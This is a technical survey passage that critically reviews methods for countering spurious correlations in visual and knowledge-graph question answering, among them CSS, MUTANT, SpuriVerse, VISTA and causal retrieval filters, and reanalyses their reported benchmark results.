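Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, automate the whole procedure. Their method, CSS, masks either objects in the image or a word in the question. Suppose a man in a photograph wears a green tie, and the question is "What color is the man's tie?" The image version works like this:

1. The program takes the nouns from the question and answer and keeps the detected objects whose category names are most similar to them. Here these might be the tie, the man and a shirt.
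2. It measures each object's contribution to the model's probability for "green", by adding up the gradient of that probability over the object's vector. Invented values might be 2.0 for the tie, 0.5 for the man and 0.3 for the shirt.
3. A softmax turns these values into shares of 0.71, 0.16 and 0.13. The program masks the fewest objects whose shares add up to more than 0.65, which is just the tie.
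4. It runs the model on the tie alone. If "green" is among the top answers, the program removes "green" from the correct answers for the masked image. Nothing replaces it, so the target is zero for every candidate answer, which amounts to "not green".
5. The model trains on the masked image with this target, in addition to the original item.

The question version keeps "what color" and masks the remaining word that contributes most, probably "tie". The program picks one of the two versions at random for each training item.

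The usual headline result for CSS is 58.95% on VQA-CP v2, but this is for CSS combined with Learned-Mixin and its penalty. The gain depends heavily on the base model:

| Base model | Without CSS | Word masking | Object masking | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68% | 40.05% | 40.98% | 41.16% |
| Fixed product | 39.86% | 40.73% | 49.65% | 48.32% |
| RUBi | 45.23% | 46.31% | 46.00% | 46.67% |
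| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.45% | 56.66% | 58.23% | 58.95% |

CSS adds only 1.5 points to plain UpDn, possibly because the label "not green" doesn't specify which answer should score higher instead. UpDn could fit the masked items by lowering all its scores whenever something is missing, and still answer intact images from the language prior.

Chen and colleagues also report that CSS makes the model rely on objects that are more relevant, raising the relevance score from 29.7% to 33.4%. But they measure relevance by the similarity between an object's category and the nouns in the question and answer. CSS uses the same measure to choose what to mask, so the test is partly circular.

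### MUTANT: editing images and questions

MUTANT, a method by Gokhale and colleagues, usually supplies a new answer instead of only ruling out the old one. It removes objects and inverts colors, as described earlier, and uses simple rules to get the answers. For example, removing $m$ of $n$ people changes the count to $n - m$, and removing every dog makes "no" the answer to "Is there a dog?"

Question edits make up 72% of the 680,000 new items. Some insert a negation ("Is the lady not holding the baby?"), which flips the answer. Others substitute something absent from the picture ("Is the cat holding the baby?"). Others mask a word, and the correct answer is then often a broad category, such as "number" when the noun in a "How many" question is masked.

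MUTANT also adds three components to the network's training:

- *Type exposure* predicts the type of question and rules out answers that don't fit it, while treating all the valid ones as equally possible.
- *Answer projection* trains the network to match each image and question with a word vector for the correct answer, so that it learns something about what the answers mean.
- *Pairwise consistency* compares the two versions of an item. With correct answers $a$ and $a^*$ and predictions $\hat{a}$ and $\hat{a}^*$, all as vectors, the penalty is $|\cos(a, a^*) - \cos(\hat{a}, \hat{a}^*)|$. If the correct answer changes from "two" to "one", the prediction should change by a similar amount.

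The next table compares the two methods, with UpDn as the underlying network throughout.

| Training | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes or no | Number | Other | VQA v2, all | VQA v2, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.74% | 42.27% | 11.93% | 46.05% | 63.48% | 81.18% |
| Learned-Mixin with penalty | 52.45% | 69.81% | 44.46% | 45.54% | 61.64% | 77.85% |
| The same with CSS | 58.95% | 84.37% | 49.42% | 48.21% | 59.91% | 73.25% |
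| MUTANT, new items only | 50.16% | 61.45% | 35.87% | 50.14% | not reported | not reported |
| MUTANT, complete | 61.72% | 88.90% | 49.68% | 50.78% | 62.56% | 82.07% |

(Niu and colleagues give only 56.4% for Learned-Mixin with the penalty on VQA v2, so that figure varies between implementations.)

MUTANT loses less than a point of accuracy on VQA v2, while the CSS combination loses 3.6. The counterfactual examples account for 10.4 points of MUTANT's gain on VQA-CP and the added components for another 11.6, so its 61.72% accuracy there doesn't measure the effect of counterfactual data alone. With LXMERT, the full MUTANT method reached 69.52% on VQA-CP but lowered accuracy on VQA v2 from 74.16% to 70.24%. LXMERT's usual pretraining data overlaps with VQA-CP, which may have inflated the VQA-CP score.

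Unlike CSS, MUTANT scores lower when combined with Learned-Mixin, falling from 61.72% to 55.38% with UpDn. Gokhale and colleagues suspect that Learned-Mixin removes useful language context along with the harmful bias.

### Gradient supervision

CSS trains on the two versions of an item as separate examples. *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision* (Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel, 2020) argues that this wastes information, because the difference between the versions indicates which features should affect the answer.

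Suppose two numbers describe an image. The first is 1 if a green tie is visible, the second is 1 if the setting is formal, and each is 0 otherwise. The original image is (1, 1) and its answer is "green". The masked version is (0, 1) and its answer is not "green". A classifier that scores "green" as 0.6 times the first number plus 0.8 times the second gives the original 1.4 and the masked version 0.8. With a threshold of 1.1, it classifies both correctly, although it relies mostly on the setting. It fails on a green tie in an informal setting, which scores 0.6.

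*Gradient supervision* penalizes such a classifier. Let $g$ be the gradient of the network's score with respect to its input, and $\hat{g}$ the difference between the two versions, in the direction that should raise the score. The added loss is

$$L_{GS} = 1 - \frac{g \cdot \hat{g}}{\|g\|\,\|\hat{g}\|}$$

In the example, $g$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $\hat{g}$ is (1, 0), so the loss is 0.4. It falls to zero only if the classifier ignores the setting.

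For VQA, Teney and colleagues made the pairs by masking relevant image regions. Training on the pairs as ordinary data gave 46.0% on VQA-CP v2, and gradient supervision raised this slightly, to 46.8%. Accuracy on validation questions fell from 63.3% to 62.4%. On a smaller test set, the gain was larger but still small, from 44.2% to 46.2%. The supplement to *Learning What Makes a Difference* explains that this set was limited to questions with a human attention map. With a weaker base model, trained only on questions that were neither yes-or-no nor about numbers, gradient supervision lowered the VQA-CP score slightly, from 45.0% to 44.7%.

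### Whether new examples defeat the purpose of VQA-CP

If every "Is there a" question in the training part of VQA-CP has the answer "yes", the test questions have the answer "no". Removing the object from a training photograph changes the answer to "no", which creates the missing combination of prefix and answer. A network can then score higher because "no" has become a common answer to these questions, without using the image any better. The same doubt applies to a regularizer based on random images, which a later section covers.

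A network that learned only that "yes" and "no" are equally common would get about 50% of yes-or-no questions right, so MUTANT must have learned something more to score 88.9% on those in VQA-CP. But it scores only 82.1% on the yes-or-no questions in VQA v2, and the CSS combination scores 84.4% on those in VQA-CP and 73.3% on those in VQA v2. A model that simply used the image well should do about equally well on both datasets. The questions differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the higher scores on VQA-CP, where the usual answers are wrong, suggest that both models have learned to favor answers that were rare in training.

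Teney and colleagues object to any method that uses knowledge of how VQA-CP was built, such as its list of question prefixes. CSS uses the dataset's question types to decide which words not to mask, and MUTANT's type exposure evens out the answers within each type.

Gokhale and colleagues reply that their edits use no information about the test answers. They also show that for "How many", "What sport" and "What color" questions, the answers in the edited data are close to those in the original training set, apart from the new category answers. The comparison does not include yes-or-no questions, where MUTANT gains most.

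Changing the data is a legitimate remedy in practice. Someone who builds a VQA system has no reason to keep a defective training set fixed, and the second version of VQA came from collecting counterexamples. As Teney and colleagues point out, edited pairs also carry information that more data from the same biased source would lack. But when a model trains on edited pairs, its VQA-CP score partly measures whether the edits supplied the cases that the split had removed. A test with a change that the edits didn't cover would be more informative.

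### Wrong labels, traces of editing and missed shortcuts

Automatic labels are often doubtful. In CSS, the label depends on the current model. If the model can't predict "green" from the tie alone, an image with the tie masked is still labeled "green". Detected regions also overlap, so the man's vector may still encode the tie's color after the tie's vector is removed, in which case the label "not green" is wrong. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), which extends CSS, assigns soft answers instead.

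MUTANT has other labeling problems. For a blue shirt, it labels "What is not the color of the man's shirt?" with "magenta", although any color except blue would be correct. Color inversion can also give the wrong color name. Pure blue inverts to yellow, but the muted blue of a real shirt, with red, green and blue values of 70, 110 and 160, inverts to 185, 145 and 95, which is closer to tan.

Edits can leave traces that become shortcuts. CSS masks only what it identifies as critical, so a visible gap is a sign that the usual answer is wrong. MUTANT fills the gaps, partly to hide their outlines. It also removes some irrelevant objects without changing the answer, which makes traces of editing a less reliable sign that the answer has changed.

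An edit can also miss the shortcut, or even strengthen it. CSS uses the model's own gradients to find critical objects. Suppose a model infers sunny weather from a surfboard, and the surfboard is among the objects that CSS considers. CSS will identify the surfboard as the largest contributor, mask it, and label the result "not sunny", which teaches the model that the surfboard matters. Filtering objects by the nouns in the question and answer makes such mistakes less likely, but doesn't rule them out.

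### SpuriVerse: from observed errors to training data

SpuriVerse, the 2025 benchmark mentioned earlier, starts from the errors that a multimodal model actually makes. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes five steps:

1. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions from four VQA benchmarks and got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which errors were due to spurious correlations and named the misleading features. This left 1,717 errors, of which human annotators accepted 194.
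3. For each error, GPT-4o described two scenes with the same correct answer, one with the misleading feature and one without it. For a question about the weather, both scenes might be sunny, with a person holding an umbrella in only one of them.
4. An image generator made ten pictures of each scene, and people checked them.
5. The researchers kept an item if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the feature. This left 124.

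Each item in the benchmark consists of the original photograph and the ten generated pictures with the misleading feature. Step 5 gives direct evidence that the feature matters, but a 30-point gap is only three pictures. If a model had a 70% chance of getting each picture right with or without the feature, it would show such a gap about 11% of the time. Some items may therefore have passed by luck.

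| Model | Original photographs | Generated pictures | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

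All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, so they tended to choose the same tempting wrong answers as GPT-4o. The 37.1% quoted earlier is the best score of a closed model. The gap in accuracy between these questions and ordinary ones overstates the effect of the misleading features, because GPT-4o's errors probably also include questions that are hard or unclear for other reasons.

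Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped GPT-4o somewhat but not the two open models tested. Warning the model about misleading features and asking it to describe them before answering worked better. This raised accuracy on the original photographs from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o and from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with little or no loss on ordinary questions.

For fine-tuning, the researchers held out a fifth of the correlations, about 25, and repeated the experiment with five different splits. These are the average scores on the held-out photographs and on ordinary questions:

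| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-11B, held-out | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, held-out | Llama-3.2-11B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 35.2% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 34.4% | 71.2% | 79.8% |
| Original photographs | 59.2% | 45.6% | 66.5% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures | 80.0% | 78.4% | 56.8% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

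Fine-tuning on some spurious correlations therefore also helped with others, but the version that helped most lowered scores on ordinary questions by 14 to 17 points. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* suggests that the models had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions. They may instead have learned to reject whichever answer looked most obvious, since the obvious answer was wrong throughout the fine-tuning data.

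A third possible explanation is the position of the correct answer among the options. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* that over 60% of the correct answers in SpuriVerse are option B. A model that always chose B would do about as well as Llama did after fine-tuning on the original photographs. A preference for B can't easily account for scores near 80%, but it may account for some of the gain. Repeating the experiment with shuffled options would show how much.

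### Controlled visual inputs

Ye and colleagues used SpuriVerse to test a different remedy, which limits the image information available to the part of the system that chooses the answer. In their system, VISTA, a language model receives the question but not the image. It sends simple queries to a frozen vision model, which doesn't receive the original question and has instructions to refuse any query that requires more than perception.

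One example question is whether some men are assembling parts of a building. Qwen2.5-VL on its own answered "yes" because of scaffolding and the men's clothes. VISTA used a query about what the men were doing and correctly answered "no". Reinforcement learning on 641 questions trained VISTA's language model to choose its queries, with a reward only for correct final answers. The table shows results with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the vision model and SpuriVerse's options shuffled. SeedBench is a set of everyday questions.

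| System | SpuriVerse | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model alone, direct answer | 37.5% | 75.3% |
| Vision model alone, step-by-step reasoning | 47.4% | 77.6% |
| Vision model alone, reinforcement learning | 44.5% | 78.0% |
| VISTA, untrained | 46.3% | 68.9% |
| VISTA, reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 76.4% |

VISTA's main reported gain of 16.3 points is over answering directly. Its gain over step-by-step reasoning is 6.4 points, and it also uses a second model and about seven rounds of queries per question. Letting the vision model answer every query lowered the SpuriVerse score only to 51.4%, so the refusals explain a small part of the gain.

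Ye and colleagues also argue theoretically that limiting the information reduces overfitting. They bound the expected difference between training loss and true loss by $\sqrt{2T \ln K}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds of queries and $K$ is the number of possible replies, including a refusal. But the loss lies between 0 and 1, so the difference can never exceed 1, and even with one round and two possible replies the bound is 1.18. The theorem therefore doesn't limit overfitting any further, and the case for VISTA rests on the experiments.

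### What hard-negative fine-tuning teaches

A *hard negative* keeps the image and question the same but gives a wrong answer that differs from the correct one in a single detail, such as "left of" instead of "right of". In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions with two hard negatives each. The questions covered spatial relations, colors, counting, and relations such as who is wearing what. The loss rewarded the correct answer and penalized the model unless that answer scored higher than each negative by a margin.

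Training raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on new questions of the same kind from 48.5% to 51.1% with the image, and from 39.2% to 44.6% with a gray square in place of the image. Most of what the model learned was therefore about the text. Training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3%, so the hard negatives had no measurable benefit.

The results were better on CV-Bench, an independent benchmark. The table shows accuracy on its two-option questions about spatial relations, averaged over both orders of the options:

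| Fine-tuning questions | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 62.8% | 63.8% |
| All types | 60.8% | 85.9% | 69.8% |
| Spatial only | 64.5% | 87.1% | 68.7% |
| All except spatial | 57.6% | 66.1% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain required training on spatial questions, so practice with the format doesn't explain it. Chodavarapu also trained LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right". Its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all the spatial questions. As with SpuriVerse, some of the learning carried over to cases the training had not covered.

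The improvement didn't carry over to every format. On true-or-false statements about spatial relations, no model gained more than about 3 points. On POPE's adversarial questions, where half the objects are absent, LLaVA-1.5's share of "yes" answers rose from 43% to 62% after fine-tuning on all types, and its accuracy fell by 4.8 points.

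## Spurious relations and causal filters in knowledge-graph question answering

A knowledge graph stores its evidence as separate facts, so a system can delete a misleading fact before it answers. This is simpler than editing a misleading object out of a photograph, and it leaves no visible trace. Several KGQA methods therefore add a *causal filter*, meant to remove relations or evidence that only correlate with the answer. Such a filter helps if misleading facts often cause wrong answers and it rarely deletes facts needed for the answer.

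### How a graph produces spurious evidence

Take three invented television shows, and for each one ask who its nominee was.

| Show | "Host" in the graph | "Nominee" in the graph | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ann | Ann | Ann |
| B | Ben | Cara | Cara |
| C | Dev | missing | Eli |

For show A, as in the earlier example of Jeff Probst, following the relation "host" gives the right answer even though it is the wrong relation. For show C, the graph has no entity linked to the show by the correct relation, and the nearest person is the host.

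Missing facts can even make the wrong relation the better rule in training. Suppose the training set has 100 such shows, the host is also the nominee for 90 of them, and the graph lacks the nominee for 20 otherwise typical shows. Following the host relation then gives the right answer for 90 shows, while following the nominee relation gives it for 80. In a new set of 100 shows, the graph again lacks 20 nominees, but the host is the nominee for only 30, so the host relation gives 30 right answers and the nominee relation still gives 80.

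| Rule | Correct in training | Correct on new shows |
|---|---|---|
| Follow "nominee" | 80 | 80 |
| Follow "host" | 90 | 30 |
| Follow "nominee", or "host" if it is missing | 98 | 86 |

The first rule is the intended one, but it has the lowest training score. The third rule has the highest score on both sets, although it gives 14 wrong answers on the new shows where the first rule would give no answer. A benchmark that counts only correct answers rewards this guessing.

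Frequent relations also have an advantage over rare ones. Suppose 900 training questions about shows ask for the host and 100 ask for the nominee. A new question is worded ambiguously, and its wording is four times as likely in a nominee question as in a host question. The odds of host to nominee are 900 × 1 to 100 × 4, so a system that fits the training data gives "host" a probability of 69%. Like the language prior in VQA, this is a reasonable guess only if the mix of questions stays the same.

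Ma, Gao and colleagues (2024) describe a related error in systems that match relations to the words of the question. In their example, the system has gone from the film *Albert Nobbs* to the actor Glenn Close and then to *Air Force One*. The next relation should be the film's language, but the system may follow "starred by" again because it appears in the question. DoG, their system, rewrites the question after each hop to remove the relations already used. Three language-model roles, one of them a critic, work on each rewrite in turn.

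### Filters learned from the graph

One possible design for a filter on relations has two components. The first compares each pair of relations in a group and discards those that disagree with the rest. The second is an encoder-decoder that learns latent factors, which are hidden variables that summarize the data. These factors are meant to be independent of the confounder.

The first component could help only if most of the group is relevant to the question, because agreement within a group is itself a correlation. Suppose, as an invented example, that the group for a question about an award contains "nominee", "winner", "award category" and "host". The first three have similar meanings, so a filter based on agreement correctly drops "host". But if the group contains "host", "presenter", "star" and "nominee", the same filter drops "nominee", which is relevant.

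The second component faces the same problem as the image methods that estimate an unrecorded confounder. A real confounder can also carry useful information. If famous people are more likely to host and more likely to be nominated, fame is a confounder, but it also helps a system decide which of two people with the same name a question means.

*CausE* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) applies a similar idea to knowledge-graph completion, the task of predicting missing facts. Completion models represent each entity and relation as a vector, called an embedding. CausE learns separate embeddings for the confounder, estimates their effect by a causal intervention, and trains the model to make stable predictions. Zhang and Zhang report that it outperforms earlier completion models.

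A completion model could supply the missing nominee of show C, but it could also learn the same shortcut and fill in the host instead. These models are usually tested by hiding some of a graph's facts and measuring how well the model recovers them. The hidden facts follow the same patterns as the rest of the graph, so a model that predicted the host as the nominee would do well on the first set of 100 shows.

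### CausalRAG2: spurious as unimportant

Newer filters mostly use language models. They belong to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system looks up relevant material and puts it in the model's prompt. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRAG2*, build their graph from documents:

1. A language model extracts entities and relations from the text. A clustering algorithm divides the resulting graph into modules, and a summary describes each module.
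2. The model reads the summaries of two modules and judges whether a causal connection between them is plausible. If so, the system joins them with a "causal gate", which later searches can cross.
3. For each question, a search starts from the best-matching entities and modules and expands along the graph's links and the gates.
4. The model sorts the retrieved items into two lists, and the system answers from the first. The prompt describes the first list as the most important items, which make up the causal graph, and the second as "the least important items as the spurious information".

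Wang and colleagues use "causal" to mean the logical dependencies and sequences of events that a text describes, and they state that they do not mean causal discovery from data. In practice, spurious items are those that the model rates as unimportant to the question. This definition covers irrelevant facts but could easily miss the kind of shortcut in the example above. The host of a show looks important to a question about its nominee, so the model may well put that fact on the first list.

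The ablation of the gates used 500 questions about computer science papers. In the table, F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, and context recall measures how much of the reference evidence the system retrieved.

| Which modules the gates connect | F1 | Context recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 23.9% | 59.3% |
| Pairs with the most similar summaries | 24.9% | 59.4% |
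| Pairs judged causal | 31.6% | 61.0% |
| Pairs judged causal, plus 25% random ones | 27.9% | 60.4% |
| Pairs judged causal, minus 25% | 28.6% | 57.3% |

The choice of gates clearly matters, since the first three versions had the same number of them. Causal gates raised F1 by 7.8 points over random ones but context recall by only 1.7, so most of the benefit probably comes from retrieving less distracting material. The comparison doesn't isolate causality, because a language model chose the causal pairs, while the others were picked at random or by a simple similarity score. A fairer comparison would have the same language model pick modules that are useful to read together, with no mention of causes.

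Two experts accepted 191 of 200 sampled gates as valid causal relationships. This suggests that few gates are wrong, but it does not show how many valid connections the model missed.

In a separate ablation, adding the modules or the gates without the filter raised context recall but lowered F1. Adding the filter reversed the loss, so some form of selection was useful. The stability of the selections varied by model. Wang and colleagues ran the filter three times on the same questions and measured the overlap between the selected items, where 1 means identical selections. The overlap averaged 0.96 for Qwen3-4B, 0.85 for the much larger GPT-oss-120B and 0.53 for Llama-3.2-3B.

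### Ca2KG: prompts as interventions

Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) address overconfidence in *When to Trust*. Their method, Ca2KG, asks a language model the same question three times with the same retrieved facts, without deleting any. The first prompt is ordinary. In the second, the model must assume that its previous answer was wrong because the facts were poor, and in the third, that it was wrong because the model misused them. A final prompt compares the three answers.

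"Causal" here refers to the effect of the prompt on the answer. Ren and colleagues treat the prompts as interventions and condition on the question to adjust for it as a confounder. But every question receives all three prompts, so the question can't influence which prompt it gets and no adjustment is needed. The calculation also can't show whether the model followed a spurious relation, because no prompt changes the facts.

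The final step gives each answer $a$ a score under each prompt and combines the scores into an index:

$$\text{index}(a) = \text{average score} \times \big(1 - (\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score})\big)$$

The second factor is meant to penalize answers whose support varies between prompts. But the instructions for the final prompt, as Ren and colleagues print them, set each answer's score under all three prompts to its share of the three votes. If the answers are "Ann", "Ann" and "Ben", "Ann" scores 0.67 under every prompt and "Ben" scores 0.33. Each answer's highest and lowest scores are therefore equal, so the second factor is 1 and the index reduces to a majority vote. If the model answers with the host all three times, the host gets full confidence.

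The table shows accuracy with GPT-3.5 on two KGQA benchmarks, MetaQA and WebQSP.

| Version | MetaQA, 1 hop | MetaQA, 3 hops | WebQSP, 1 hop | WebQSP, 3 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 55.4% | 17.7% | 34.0% | 3.1% |
| Ca2KG without the two added prompts | 86.5% | 81.7% | 75.2% | 79.1% |
| Complete Ca2KG | 87.6% | 89.6% | 76.9% | 81.9% |

Removing the two counterfactual prompts leaves between 89% and 97% of the gain over ordinary retrieval. Most of the gain must therefore come from other differences, such as the wording of the first prompt or its strict answer format.

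The added prompts do more for calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. On one-hop MetaQA questions, they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 13.4 to 6.7 percentage points. The voting rule may explain much of this. A single answer always gets 100% of the votes, and therefore 100% confidence, so its calibration error equals its error rate, here 13.5%. With three answers, confidence can be lower when they disagree. Asking the ordinary prompt three times with some randomness would also allow this, so comparing Ca2KG with that version would show whether the counterfactual wording adds anything.

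### Front-door intervention for tables

*Causality Meets the Table* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses questions about tables, which resemble small knowledge graphs in that each cell links a row to a value. The confounder it considers is the tendency of certain words to appear together in language models' training text. If that text often says that a certain club won the league, a model may name that club whatever the table contains. The paper's method, CIT, generates variants of the question and reasons over them, guided by the front-door formula.

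The method is causal in the standard sense, so it needs a valid mediator. A model's written reasoning would be a doubtful choice, because the word associations that bias the answer can also bias the reasoning. For example, a model that associates a certain club with winning may misread the table in its first step, and may make the same mistake on every variant of the question.

Yang and colleagues report the best results to date on several benchmarks, with gains for various language models. Higher scores don't establish that the method removed the confounding, since making several attempts at a question often works better than making one. The useful comparison is again with a majority vote over the same number of ordinary attempts. A test on tables whose contents contradict well-known facts would measure the bias directly.

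### Corrupting the graph

A filter can improve answers only if the model uses the facts it receives. Raman, Chan and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020). They trained models with an intact graph, then corrupted the graph without retraining the models.

The models, RN and MHGRN, answer multiple-choice questions that require common sense. Both combine a text network, BERT, with a vector computed from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts such as (child, at location, classroom). Raman and colleagues tried five ways of corrupting every fact in the graph. In the first four, they swapped relations between facts at random, replaced each relation with the least plausible one, connected entities to the wrong partners, or deleted all but ten facts. In the fifth, they trained a program to choose implausible relations that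 reduced the model's accuracy as little as possible.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text network alone | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| Original graph | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Relations swapped | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| Least plausible relations | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
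| Wrong partners | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Relations chosen by the program | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Graph vector replaced by zeros | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

On OpenBookQA, accuracy hardly changed even with almost no graph left, so the facts available at test time can't explain the 5 or 6 points that these models gained over the text network. Over half of the gain remained with a vector of zeros. Training with a graph may have improved the text network itself, or the gain may come from some other difference in training.

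On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simpler corruptions removed the entire gain or more, as one would expect if the models were using the facts. One likely reason is that its questions come from ConceptNet, so the graph is more relevant to them.

The program's relations preserved about half of the gain on CommonsenseQA, although they were much less plausible. A separate model that rates how likely each fact is gave the original graph an average of 0.94 and the altered one about 0.32. This shows that a graph can be mostly nonsense to people and still help a model. It doesn't show that the model ignores relations, because the program searched specifically for changes that would preserve the model's performance.

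Raman and colleagues also asked people to rate the path that MHGRN attended to most for each answer. Paths from the *original* graph averaged 0.08 for usefulness on CommonsenseQA and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the model had answered all the questions correctly. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, but ratings this low are a reason to be wary of using attention to decide which relations a filter should keep.

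These models can often answer from the text alone, with the graph as a supplement. In ordinary KGQA, the answer is an entity in the graph, so deleting almost every fact would usually make the question impossible to answer.

### Keeping the answer path and replacing the rest

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, ran a test closer to current systems, using 125 questions about Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph. Each question comes with a reference query, and the facts that this query uses are the question's *answer path*. Every prompt contained 50 facts. The answer path made up 23 of them on average, and the rest were distractors, real facts about nearby entities. Canedo replaced a varying share of the distractors, from none to all, with facts retrieved for a different question.

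Replacing all of them changed F1 by an average of +0.003 across four language models, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.019 to +0.031. The change was also small, at +0.015, on the 48 questions that models couldn't answer at all without facts, though the interval was wider, from −0.035 to +0.066. This suggests that the small effect isn't just due to models already knowing the answers and ignoring the prompt.

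The result is relevant to spurious relations as well as irrelevant facts. The original distractors came from the same part of the graph as the answer, where a host may well appear next to a nominee. If models often mistook such neighbors for the answer, replacing them with unrelated facts should have raised F1 noticeably. In a separate test, F1 stayed between 0.730 and 0.752 with inputs ranging from the answer path alone to 200 facts.

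Removing the answer path had a far greater effect. In the second row of the next table, all the facts belong to another question. The strict prompt told six models to use only the facts provided, while the other prompts let them use their own knowledge.

| Facts in the prompt | Strict prompt | Own knowledge allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts for another question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
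| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

The score of 0.231 comes almost entirely from the models' memory. When given another question's facts, the models had an F1 of 0.551 on questions they could answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. The score would presumably be close to zero on a company's private graph, which a model has never seen.

The last row also shows how easily a comparison can mislead when the prompts differ. Canedo first compared the strict prompt with facts to a freer prompt without them, and the graph appeared to lower F1 by 0.338 on four-hop questions. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the graph appeared to raise F1 by 0.147, though the 12 four-hop questions are too few to establish a benefit. Canedo retracted the first result. A test of a causal filter can go wrong in the same way if the filtered and unfiltered versions use different instructions.

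### What the results imply for filtering

For systems like those in Canedo's test, a filter can lower F1 much more than it can raise it. Removing all distractors might raise F1 by 0.03, a generous estimate given the results above, while losing the answer path lowers it by about 0.57 with the strict prompt. A filter that deleted the path for just over 5% of questions would cancel that gain. It therefore makes sense to improve a retriever's chance of finding the answer path before trying to remove other facts.

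A filter may still be worthwhile for reasons other than accuracy, since fewer facts make a shorter and cheaper prompt. Canedo also asked the models to cite the facts they used, and the share of citations that matched facts in the prompt fell from 0.914 to 0.888 as unrelated facts replaced the distractors. Removing unrelated facts could therefore make citations a little more accurate in a system that shows its evidence to users.

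Three limits of the experiment leave room for filters that improve accuracy:

- The added facts were harmless. None of them was chosen to contradict the answer or resemble it. Canedo cites a study in which deliberately misleading facts lowered the F1 of RoG, another graph-based system, from 70% to 38%.
- The reference query supplied the answer path, so no retriever had to find it. If a retriever follows "host" and never fetches the nominee, deleting facts from the prompt can't repair the error.
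- The models had not trained on these benchmarks. A smaller network trained on question-answer pairs may have learned a preference for "host" that a large language model doesn't have.

Facts outside the answer path can also be useful. *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) compares training a model on one-hop medical questions with and without supporting facts from the surrounding graph. The model trained with supporting facts did better on three- to five-hop questions for every disease tested. For gastroparesis, a stomach disorder, the gain was about 2 points at each length. A filter that treated everything outside the path as spurious would remove such facts from the training data.

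For multi-hop text questions, Guo and colleagues use subtraction to lower the scores of answers supported by disconnected evidence. This leaves the text intact, so it avoids the risk of deleting evidence.

### Relations that never occur in training

GrailQA, a benchmark built on the graph Freebase, tests whether a system can handle relations it did not learn from the benchmark. It covers 3,720 relations in 86 domains, and its test questions have three levels of generalization. Suppose the training questions ask for the hosts of shows and, separately, for the spouses of people:

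- At the *i.i.d.* level (short for independent and identically distributed), a test question has the same form as the training questions, such as one that asks for the host of another show.
- At the *compositional* level, it combines familiar relations in a new way, such as asking for the spouse of a show's host.
- At the *zero-shot* level, it needs something that training did not cover, such as the relation "nominee".

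A system that has only learned which relation usually goes with which wording can do well at the first level but has no such pattern to use at the third. A learned filter has the same weakness. If it evaluates relations by how they appear in the training questions, it has no evidence about "nominee" and may discard that relation as an exception.

The zero-shot level still doesn't directly test for spurious relations. It removes the learned link between wording and relation, whereas VQA-CP makes the link misleading. A system can fail at the zero-shot level simply because it doesn't understand the new relation. A KGQA version of VQA-CP would keep the same relations but change how often they lead to the same answer, as in the two sets of shows above.

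With GPT-3.5, DoG answered 77.8% of a sample of GrailQA questions correctly, compared with 68.7% for an earlier system, ToG. With three other language models, DoG scored between 74.6% and 80.0%. Ma and colleagues report one figure for all levels combined, so the gain could come from familiar relations as well as new ones. The levels are also less informative for language models in general, because a relation absent from GrailQA's training questions may be common in the text from which the model learned.

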